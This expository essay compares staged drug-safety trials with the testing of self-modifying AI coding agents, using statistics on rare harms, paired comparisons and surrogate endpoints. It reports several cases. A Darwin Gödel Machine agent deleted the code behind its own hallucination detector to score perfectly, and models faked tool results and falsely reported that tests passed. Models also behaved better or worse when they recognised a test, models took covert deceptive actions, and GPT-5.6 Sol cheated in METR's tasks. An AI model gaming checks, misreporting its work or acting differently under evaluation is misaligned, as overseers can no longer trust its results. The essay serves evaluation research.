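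An agent could easily make the same mistake, because running many copies in parallel saves time. If a change makes the agent delete its working folder at the end of every task, 50 copies will delete 50 folders before anyone looks at the results. Running the first few tasks one at a time limits the loss to one folder. A short wait after each task also helps, since some damage appears only when another program next tries to use the files. The first tasks should also be ones where the worst imaginable failure is acceptable, because mild results on the isolated copy may hide a severe reaction, as mild results in the monkeys did.

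### Why both versions should face the same tasks

Suppose the current version solves 50 of 100 tasks and the modified version solves 56 of a different 100. The second set may have been easier. Even if it wasn't, two equally good agents would typically differ by about seven points by chance, so a gap of six is little evidence of improvement.

If both versions face the same 100 tasks, the agent can see which results changed. The modified version might solve the 50 tasks that the current version solved and six more. If the change had no effect, each differing result would be equally likely to favour either version, and all six would favour the modified version only once in 64 times. The modified version could instead solve 26 new tasks and fail 20 that the current version solved. It would still solve 56 tasks, but a split at least that favourable would happen by chance almost one time in four.

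Pairing works because both versions tend to score low on the same tasks. Miller measures the noise in the difference between two average scores by its variance, which is the sum of the variances of the two versions' scores, minus twice their covariance, all divided by the number of tasks. The covariance measures how much the two versions' scores rise and fall together from task to task. An unpaired comparison has no covariance to subtract. In Miller's worked example, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance by a third. A modified version is usually almost identical to the current one, so their scores should correlate more strongly and pairing should remove more of the noise.

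Some noise remains because a language model's answers to the same question vary between runs, but researchers can reduce it by averaging the results of repeated runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the smallest statistically significant difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models tested on separate sets of problems had to differ by 11 percentage points. Testing both on the same problems cut this to 8, and also averaging over repeated runs cut it to between 2 and 4.

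*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) turns paired comparison into an acceptance rule. The rule ignores tasks where both versions succeed or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on the modified version at each remaining task, so the stake grows by half when the modified version wins and halves when it loses. The agent adopts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer run with some losses. If the modified version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the agent checks. The 5% limit applies to each change separately, so a long series of changes needs further protection.

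In the experiments, small language models solved school mathematics problems by following written instructions, and a separate model proposed edits to those instructions. One available edit was useful, while many others made little difference or did harm. Agents that kept any edit that raised their score on 40 problems made about three changes per run, and 30 to 42% of those changes brought no gain on 120 fresh problems. Agents that used the betting rule adopted only the useful edit. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did equally well, so demanding strong evidence mattered more here than the betting. The experiments covered only small models and edits to instructions, with five runs per setting.

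Even an accurate average can mislead. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the same average difference can come from small gains on most tasks, from a few large reversals, or from two systems each solving tasks that the other fails. For an agent with users, the last case may be worse than no change, since some users would find that it now fails at jobs it used to do well. Task-by-task results let the agent stop a change that breaks something important even if the total goes up.

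### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that tests an agent's changes to its own code on progressively larger sets of tasks. It starts with one coding agent, which has a fixed language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. At first, the editing tool could only overwrite whole files. One of the improvements the system found was to let the tool replace a single passage.

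Each of the system's 80 rounds follows the same loop:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. An agent with score s (the share of tasks solved) and n working children gets a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))), divided by 1 + n. Strong agents with few children are therefore the likeliest parents, but weak ones also have a chance.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, usually reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
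3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the copy, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, each new agent first attempted 10 tasks, which checked whether it could still edit code. Agents that passed attempted 50 more. Those that solved over 40% of the 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive went on to 200 tasks in all. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, an agent had to solve over 40% of the first 10 tasks to reach 50.

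The small stages had weaknesses. The first 10 SWE-bench tasks all came from Django, a tool for building websites, and the next 50 came from Django and one other project. A change that damaged the agent's work on scientific software could have gone unnoticed until the 200-task stage, which few agents reached. The best agent on Polyglot eventually solved 30.7% of the full set. If the first 10 tasks were typical of that set, an agent that good would have passed the 40% rule only about one time in six.

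The table compares the best agent from the full system with the results of simpler versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so at that price a trial of 5,550 tasks would cost about $32,000 for one version alone. If a change failed on 2% of tasks, its trial would usually end early and would cost about $1,350 on average.

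The stages saved money in the same way, but they were not a safety trial, because no stage counted harms or compared a child with its parent task by task. The archive also deliberately kept agents that scored worse than their parents. The line of descent that led to the best agent included two drops in score, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended it. An agent with real users could keep weaker versions for experiments and still apply a strict acceptance rule to the version it deploys.

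### How much of the gain was real?

The score on Polyglot rose by 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search, but by 16.5 points (from 14.2% to 30.7%) on the full set, which includes those 50. Some shrinkage is normal, because luck on the 50 tasks partly determined which agent the system chose.

Suppose a change lowers an agent's true score by 2 points, and the measurement has a standard error of 2 points. The change will still seem to help about one time in six. When it does, the apparent gain will average about 1 point, according to a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026). The large comparison therefore needs tasks that played no part in choosing the change. On SWE-bench, the 200 tasks in the last stage included the 60 used to select the agent for that stage.

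Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, reanalysed the system's public logs. On SWE-bench, a typical change fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Showing the system a particular failure did not make it more likely to fix that failure. It fixed the failure it was shown in 12 of 145 changes, while about 16 would be expected if the choice of failure made no difference. He then simulated a search in which changes were as likely to hurt as to help and had an average effect of zero. The best agent in a typical simulation scored 51%, close to the real system's 50%.

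The simulation used estimates from the same runs, so it shows only that selection alone could have produced the rise. If selection alone did produce it, the system was more like a company that screens thousands of compounds than one that designs a drug for a disease, and its progress depended on the quality of its tests.

Self-editing did seem to make working agents more likely. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited their own code, against 33% when the starting agent wrote every change. Still, about half of the changes broke the agent outright, which a test on an isolated copy can reveal at almost no risk.

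The gains also carried over unevenly to new conditions. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0%. On Polyglot, the advantage with a different model was only a little over one point.

### What came after it

Later systems changed how the search works. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley–Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants do. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that can compare how agents from different lines of descent handled the same task before it proposes a change. The system in *Hyperagents* also builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

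*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports that scores have risen to 78.3% on a 60-task SWE-bench set and 93.3% on Polyglot for the Mendel Gödel Machine. These scores come from a newer language model, so they don't isolate the effect of the search. Darzi and colleagues' own experiments tested the final agents on tasks withheld from the search. On 145 withheld Polyglot tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the starting agent solved 57.4%, the Huxley–Gödel method 64.0%, and their own method, which ranks edits before running them, 65.2%.

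*DarwinX* (2026) comes closest to a staged trial. Its system lets a variant become a parent on modest evidence, but requires repeated runs before treating the variant's score as reliable. It also checks that a promoted variant still solves tasks that earlier versions solved.

### The version that removed its own detector

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tried the Darwin Gödel Machine on the problem of made-up tool use. When its input was very long, the underlying model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without using the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, though it had run none. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the company that helped develop the system, adds that the agent could later take such a log as evidence that its code worked.

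The researchers ran a separate search of 150 rounds to fix this, testing each agent on three tasks. Their software put markers in the log whenever the agent actually used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant it was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for never imitating a tool call and one for using a tool every time it called the model.

One agent scored 1.67 without cheating. The changes that led to it had improved the detection of false tool calls and tried ways of removing them from the text. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it still made false claims. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, against explicit instructions, so the detector had nothing to find. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see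 it.

The cheating agent scored higher than the other one. It would also have scored higher in a trial of 5,000 tasks, because the fault was in the measurement and more tasks would have repeated it. The researchers caught the cheating because they had a record of every change and could read what the agent had done to its code. An automatic check on the isolated copy that rejected any change to the markers could have caught this particular edit before the agent attempted any task.

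## How many trial runs does it take to find a rare harm?

Running more tasks helps when a harm is rare but the tests can detect it. If the harm never appears, we can estimate an upper limit on how often it occurs.

If a change does harm on a fraction p of tasks, and each result is independent of the others, the chance that n tasks show no harm is (1 − p)^n. A large p would make a clean record unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against it. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, the usual cutoff, and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the rate of harm, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

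If a harm hasn't occurred in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended to surgeons for any n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has had no complications in the first 100 operations still can't rule out a complication rate of 3%.

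If all 3,000 people in a large phase III trial take the drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If only half take the drug and the rest take a placebo, the rate could be 1 in 500. The table gives the chance of missing rarer harms altogether.

| True rate of harm | Chance that 3,000 patients on the drug show no case | Chance that 5,550 tasks show no case | Trials needed for a 95% chance of one case |
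|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.4% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 57% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 95% | 300,000 |

The staged trial has stages of 50, 500 and 5,000 tasks, or 5,550 in total, so a change that does harm once in 10,000 tasks passes all three about 57% of the time. An agent that adopted the change and did 1,000 tasks a day would then do that harm about once every ten days. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of $350 for 60 tasks, a trial of 30,000 tasks would cost $175,000 for one version.

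These figures assume that the current version never causes the same harm. Suppose it causes it once in 10,000 tasks, and the change doubles the rate. If the two versions fail on unrelated tasks, each would have to run more than 200,000 tasks to give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A case or two is weak evidence when the harm also occurs without the treatment, which is why the danger of the RotaShield vaccine was hard to see.

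### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children. In 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that it killed about 600,000 children a year worldwide but only 20 in the United States. Wyeth's RotaShield became the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus in August 1998.

About 7,000 infants had received RotaShield in studies before its release, according to the CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. Across 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants on placebo developed intussusception, an obstruction in which the bowel folds in on itself. The rate was more than twice as high in the vaccinated group, but with only six cases, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly 40% of the time. Researchers looked for a link and found none. The label still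 listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the CDC's advisers asked for monitoring after release.

The CDC later estimated that RotaShield caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. At that rate, 7,000 infants would have had 0.7 to 1.4 extra cases on average, and the chance of no extra case was between 25% and 50%. Without any vaccine, 1 infant in 2,000 to 3,000 develops the obstruction before its first birthday, so even a case the vaccine caused would have looked ordinary.

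By early July 1999, the national system for reporting vaccine side effects had received 15 reports of the obstruction in infants given RotaShield. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by then, and 14 to 16 infants would have developed the obstruction within a week of a dose by chance alone. The reports included 12 such infants, which was no more than expected by chance, according to the CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. But doctors don't report every case, so the true number was probably higher. Early data from Minnesota and a Californian health plan also pointed to a raised risk, though each had few cases. On 16 July, the CDC recommended suspending the vaccine because the three sources agreed, even though none was conclusive.

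Larger studies then confirmed the harm. One compared 429 infants who had the obstruction with 1,763 similar infants who didn't, according to the CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. Three to seven days after the first dose, vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely to develop it as unvaccinated ones. Wyeth withdrew RotaShield in October 1999.

The timing made the harm much easier to find. Over the whole first year of life, the extra cases were fewer than the ordinary ones. But in any single week, only about 1 infant in 100,000 would normally develop the obstruction, so a cluster in the week after the first dose stood out. An agent can narrow its search in the same way. If a change adds an editing tool, the agent should count wrong edits on the tasks where it used the tool, because the tool is unlikely to have caused harm on the others.

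### The trials of RotaShield's successors

Merck was already testing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, when RotaShield ran into trouble. Companies usually test a new vaccine on 5,000 to 10,000 people before sale. Merck planned for at least 60,000 infants and as many as 100,000, half of them on placebo. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), most of whom worked for Merck, describe the plan in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*.

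Even with 60,000 infants, Merck expected only eight cases of the obstruction in the weeks after vaccination. The trial therefore aimed only to show with 95% confidence that the vaccine did not raise the risk more than tenfold. Four cases in each group would just have met that target. As each case was confirmed, the trial's monitoring board checked it against a preset rule for stopping early.

The first 60,000 infants did not meet the target, so Merck enrolled about 10,000 more. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases among 34,035 vaccinated infants and five among 34,003 on placebo, all within 42 days of a dose. The relative risk, adjusted for the trial's staged design, was 1.6 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 6.4), so the trial could rule out a tenfold increase but not a doubling.

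The trial would probably have been large enough to detect RotaShield's harm. Heyse and colleagues simulated the trial with RotaShield's pattern of risk, and the board's stopping rule ended it early in 85 to 91% of simulations. With a harmless vaccine, the rule ended it early in 6% of simulations.

RotaTeq also caused the obstruction, but far less often. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) covers 507,874 first doses given after the vaccine went on sale and reports about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants. At that rate, Merck's trial would have produced about half an extra case. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* puts the risk from RotaTeq and a rival vaccine, Rotarix, at one to six extra cases per 100,000 in five countries, while studies in sub-Saharan Africa found no increase.

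Doctors still use both vaccines, because a risk that small is worth taking to prevent a dangerous disease. In Merck's trial, RotaTeq cut hospital admissions and emergency visits for the main types of rotavirus by 94.5%. *Rotavirus Vaccines*, a review, reports that the search for safer vaccines added eight years of research between RotaShield's withdrawal and the licensing of its successors. An agent's trial should likewise be as large as the possible harm warrants. Testing an agent on 30,000 tasks is justified to catch a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping a customer's database, but not the same chance of misspelling a comment.

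### Why copies of an agent are not separate patients

Copies of an agent vary less than the infants in Merck's trial, who had different genes, diets and illnesses. The copies share the same weights and instructions, so if one fails a task, the others will probably fail it too. An agent that gives 1,000 tasks to 30 copies of itself therefore learns less than it would from 30,000 independent trials.

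A formula from survey statistics shows how much this overlap reduces the information in the runs. Let m be the number of runs per task and ρ the correlation between two runs of the same task, which is 0 if the runs are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The variance of the total of m runs is the sum of m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance. This makes the variance of the total 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the runs were independent. This factor is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) credits to the statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would give the same information.

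With 30 runs per task and a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.9, or 27.1, so the 30,000 runs are equivalent to about 1,100 independent runs. Running each task 60 times instead of 30 would add the equivalent of two more. If none of the 30,000 runs showed a harm, the agent could conclude only that the harm's rate is below about 1 in 370, whereas 30,000 independent runs would support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

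A correlation of 0.9 is high but realistic. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five. Agents that take many steps can be less consistent. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran search agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of tasks that need reasoning and tools, and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. Even at 0.30, the 30,000 runs would give about as much information as 3,100 independent runs.

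These correlations are for task success, and they may not hold for rare harms. Suppose an agent, asked to free up disk space, deletes something important in 1 run out of 500. Repeating the request 1,500 times would give a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. But repeating the tasks in a test set can't reveal a harm that occurs only on an unusual task outside it. So most of the budget should go to new tasks, with many repeats only for the few where a single failure would be worst.

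The cost of new tasks also matters, since someone has to write and check each one. On Zhou and colleagues' problems, repeating runs became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 runs. They recommend starting with two or three runs per task, which is enough to estimate the correlation.

### What varied tasks can and cannot restore

Giving the 30 copies different tasks removes the overlap from repeated runs only if the tasks really differ. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) describes a test of advice on industrial maintenance, with an average of 45 questions built from each rule. Answers to questions from the same rule had correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. The whole test was therefore only as informative as about 130 independent questions, and the margin of error on a score of 75% was 7.5 points instead of 1.2. An agent that made 30,000 tasks by changing the names and numbers in a few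 hundred originals would have the same problem.

Deliberately chosen tasks can reveal a rare harm in fewer runs than a random sample. Suppose a change fails on one in ten tasks that involve time zones, and one in 1,000 of the agent's tasks involves them. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so finding the problem would take about 30,000 random tasks. Thirty tasks chosen because they involve time zones would reveal it 96% of the time.

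The rule of three applies only to the kinds of task in the trial, so it doesn't cover time zones unless someone thinks to test them. An agent that writes its own tests will probably leave out the situations it also handles badly. Copies of the agent are also alike, however varied the tasks are. When a drug harms 1 patient in 10,000, the other 9,999 may be safe because their bodies differ. But if a date format breaks the modified version, it breaks every copy that encounters it, perhaps all on the same day.

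### Harm that takes time

Some harms build up, as when an agent's memory slowly fills with wrong notes, so the length of each run matters as well as the number of runs. Suppose the notes start to cause serious mistakes after about 200 tasks. If 6,000 tasks went well with a reset after each one, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1 in 2,000 on harm in a single task, but no bound on harm after 200 tasks without a reset. The agent could instead use the 6,000 tasks for 30 runs of 200 each, but even if all 30 went well, the harm could still affect up to about one long run in ten.

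Drug trials can also miss harms that appear late. Merck reported that the extra heart attacks and strokes in APPROVe, the trial that led it to withdraw Vioxx, began only after 18 months of treatment, longer than patients typically stayed in VIGOR. The CDC said it found RotaShield's harm partly because the obstruction came soon after the dose, and it expected harms that appear late or develop gradually to be harder to find. Partly for this reason, Merck followed the infants in its RotaTeq trial for up to a year after the first dose.

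An agent can shorten the wait for a harm that depends on how much work it has done. It can do 200 tasks in a few days, whereas no company can fit three years of taking a drug into a month. But it can't shorten the wait for harms that depend on outside events. A security flaw in a program it wrote may do no damage until an attacker finds it a year later. Users may also stop checking the agent's work as they come to trust it, and miss mistakes they would once have caught.

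## Does a good trial result predict how the changed agent will behave in use?

Even a large, long and varied trial can mislead. It may measure the wrong outcome, or use tasks unlike the agent's real work. The agent may also recognise the trial and behave differently in it, which a drug cannot do.

### The CAST trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system, and many survivors then have extra beats, which come before the heart has had time to fill. Survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so a drug that suppressed the beats seemed likely to save lives. The beats were also a convenient surrogate endpoint, because a portable recorder can count them in a day.

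The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to find out whether three drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats also prevented deaths. Its patients were heart attack survivors with at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. They first took the drugs openly so that doctors could see who responded (Veeva's trial database entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Only those who responded entered the randomised, double-blind comparison with a placebo, so every patient in it had already done well on the surrogate endpoint, suppression of extra beats.

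After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989. *Final report CAST study* (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The third drug, moricizine, went on to a second trial, which also ended early because more patients died on the drug, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. Fainting, angina and repeat heart attacks were about as common on encainide and flecainide as on placebo, so a trial that measured only those outcomes would also have missed the danger.

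A surrogate endpoint is reliable only if it reflects everything the treatment does to the outcome that matters. These drugs suppressed the extra beats but raised the risk of death in some other way, which the researchers could not explain.

Philosophers of medicine disagree about what the case shows. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* attributes the usual reading to Howick, that doctors should trust statistics over reasoning about how a drug works. Holman objects that the drug industry's financial interests distorted the evidence, so the case can't settle that question. An agent that chooses its own endpoint could make both mistakes. It may rely too heavily on a plausible theory of why the endpoint matters, and its stake in the change that improves the endpoint may distort the evidence.

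### Benchmark scores as surrogate endpoints

A self-improving agent usually relies on a benchmark score as its surrogate. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues assumed that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself, because rewriting its own code is a coding task. Their system therefore favoured high-scoring agents as parents.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. After a search finished, they found the best score reached by any descendant of each agent in the search's family tree. They then measured how well this correlated with the score that the Darwin Gödel Machine would have used to judge the agent, and did the same for a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

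| What the search uses to judge an agent | Correlation with best descendant, SWE-bench | Correlation with best descendant, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Own score, Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Descendants' pooled scores, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's own score accounts for only 8 to 20% of the variation in how good its best descendant becomes (the squares of the correlations in the first two rows). The third row is Wang and colleagues' measure, which pools the test results of an agent's descendants, leaving out the branch that contains the best descendant to avoid circularity. This measure predicts better, but it can be calculated only after the agent has descendants. To use it on a proposed change, an agent would have to let an isolated copy with that change go on modifying itself for several rounds and then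 judge the results.

The correlations partly reflect how each search divided its attempts, because an agent with more descendants has more chances of producing a very good one. The quality of the descendants is also a benchmark score, so the study compares one surrogate with another. The better measure led to only slightly better agents. From a starting score of 40% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks, although the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the computing time.

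Agents may also rely on a much narrower surrogate: whether a change fixes the failure that prompted it. In one of He's experiments, a small language model revised its own written instructions after seeing a question it had got wrong. Of 27 working revisions, 14 fixed that question, about twice as many as expected if the choice of question had made no difference. But the average score on all 180 questions fell by 19 points, and only four of the 27 revisions beat the original instructions. An agent that checked only the question it had been shown would have kept those 14 revisions, at least ten of which brought no overall gain.

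Over half of the newly broken answers had a formatting error, such as a missing final line. Many revisions had rewritten the instruction that set the length and format of answers. When He allowed longer answers and marked them more leniently, the average loss was still about 10 points. In a second study, where the model could not edit that instruction, the losses were at most 1 point. An agent should therefore lock the instructions that affect every task when it makes a change to fix one of them.

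An agent also can't easily skip the trial by predicting which changes will help. Darzi and colleagues measured the effects of 96 edits and fitted a formula to predict each effect from the edit's text and the parent's score. On edits left out of the fitting, the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings was only 0.18 to 0.34. Imprecise measurements may partly explain the low correlation, since each edit was scored on just 16 tasks.

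### Do results carry over to other patients and other tasks?

External validity is the extent to which a study's result holds for people and conditions outside it. CAST showed that encainide and flecainide were dangerous for heart attack survivors with few symptoms. The researchers said it was unknown whether the result applied to other patients.

Doctors applied the CAST result to kinds of patients the trial had not studied. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that guidelines warned against flecainide and similar drugs for people with other heart conditions, such as thickened or weakened heart muscle, without data on those patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* also calls these wider warnings an overextension of the evidence. About eight in ten CAST patients had joined soon after their heart attack. Only 19% had had a blocked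 artery reopened and another 19% had had bypass surgery, so the result may also be less applicable to patients who have had those treatments.

The evidence that flecainide is safe for other patients is weaker than the evidence from CAST. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes 236 Americans who took the drug for rhythm disorders that start above the heart's main pumping chambers. Their survival over six years did not differ significantly from that of 154 patients at a research clinic. The comparison was not randomized, and it was small enough that it could easily miss a moderate increase in deaths. The guidelines' caution was reasonable, because wrongly assuming the drug is safe can kill people, which is worse than denying some of them a useful drug.

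For an agent, external validity depends on how closely the trial tasks resemble the work it will do. Wang and colleagues' best agent raised its score from 53.2% to 61.4% on the 500 SWE-bench tasks used in its search. On related tasks not used in the search, its score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. The second gain was about two-thirds the size of the first, although the new tasks were also harder. On a more recent set, with a newer language model, the agent solved only 27.0% of the tasks, but this was still above the previous best of 24.7%. The trial was a better guide to whether this agent would beat its rivals than to how many tasks it would solve.

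All three sets consist of bug reports with automatic tests. A gain on these gives little information about how the agent will handle a real user who makes a vague request, changes their mind halfway through or grants access to a company's accounts. Drug companies can't recruit a random sample of future patients, but an agent can draw its trial tasks at random from the jobs its users gave it last month, if they consent. This sample goes out of date if the change attracts new kinds of work, for example if users hear that the agent has become good at spreadsheets and start to trust it with their payroll.

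### Blinding an agent

People in a drug trial know they are in one, so they may take their tablets more regularly than they otherwise would, or feel better because of the extra attention. Blinding doesn't prevent this, because it hides only who is taking the drug. But the effect of being observed should be about the same in the drug and control groups, so comparing them removes most of it.

Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition that it is being tested. If the original and changed agents recognise tests equally often and react in the same way, a paired comparison largely cancels the effect, as it does in medicine. The comparison fails if the change makes the agent better at recognising tests.

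Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a file on 4% of tasks, but never on a task it recognises as a test. It recognises 20% of the trial tasks, so it deletes files on 3.2% of them. A change then raises recognition to 80% and has no other effect. The changed agent deletes files on 0.8% of the trial tasks, so it looks four times as careful, but it will delete just as many files in use.

Something like this may have happened in a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the researchers trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written rules against deception before acting. They measured covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. In more than 180 test environments unlike those used in training, o3's rate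 of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

The training also made the models more aware of being tested. When the researchers edited the models' written reasoning, covert actions became more common if they removed remarks about being tested and less common if they added them. Some of the thirtyfold drop may therefore come from recognising tests. On conversations that resembled ordinary use, the same training cut deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two drops were measured with different methods, so the gap between them does not show how much of the thirtyfold drop was real.

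An agent that tests its own changes may also remember that it proposed a change and expects a trial. Whoever runs the trial should remove such memories from both test copies. This is the nearest equivalent to blinding, though a copy could still recognise the test in other ways.

### What the 2026 system cards measured

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran. The 2026 cards report widespread evaluation awareness, but developers measure it in different ways, so the figures are hard to compare.

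Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview used signals inside the model, as well as its written output, to look for test awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card, the model seemed to consider that it might be in a test in about 29% of test conversations. The signals indicated silent awareness in 6.5% of individual turns, while the model wrote down its suspicion in 1.1%. Another 9.4% were unclear. A researcher who read only what the model wrote would have caught about one in seven of the clear cases. In the file-deletion example, if the modified version voiced its suspicions that rarely, discarding the tasks where it did so would raise its measured rate only from 0.8% to about 0.9%.

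In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 also had significant rates of awareness, "not always verbalized". In the summary of its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported more awareness in the model's written output than in earlier models. By November, the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gave a figure of 43%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal signals reviewed each conversation, and a judge model then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness appeared to have influenced something the model did. This is stricter than asking whether the model noticed the test, so the 43% can't be compared with the 29% for Mythos Preview.

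Other developers' models show the same tendency. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reports that awareness is much higher than before in Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and that the evidence on how it affects behaviour is mixed. The Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being tested, according to research covered by Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

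How much a model's behaviour changes when it knows it is being tested matters more than how often it knows. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives almost no estimate of this effect, not even whether the model behaves better or worse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an outside experiment that hints at the answer. It used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, changed little, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days on a single task and calls it tentative.

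Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84% of test cases but in only 5 to 24% of real ones. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it mistook the warnings for an attack. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the result suggests that a trial could reject a good change if the change made the agent guess wrongly about the trial's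 purpose.

### When the result depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026 the research organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On its standard setup, it detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated. The estimated time horizon changed enormously depending on how METR treated those attempts.

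| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
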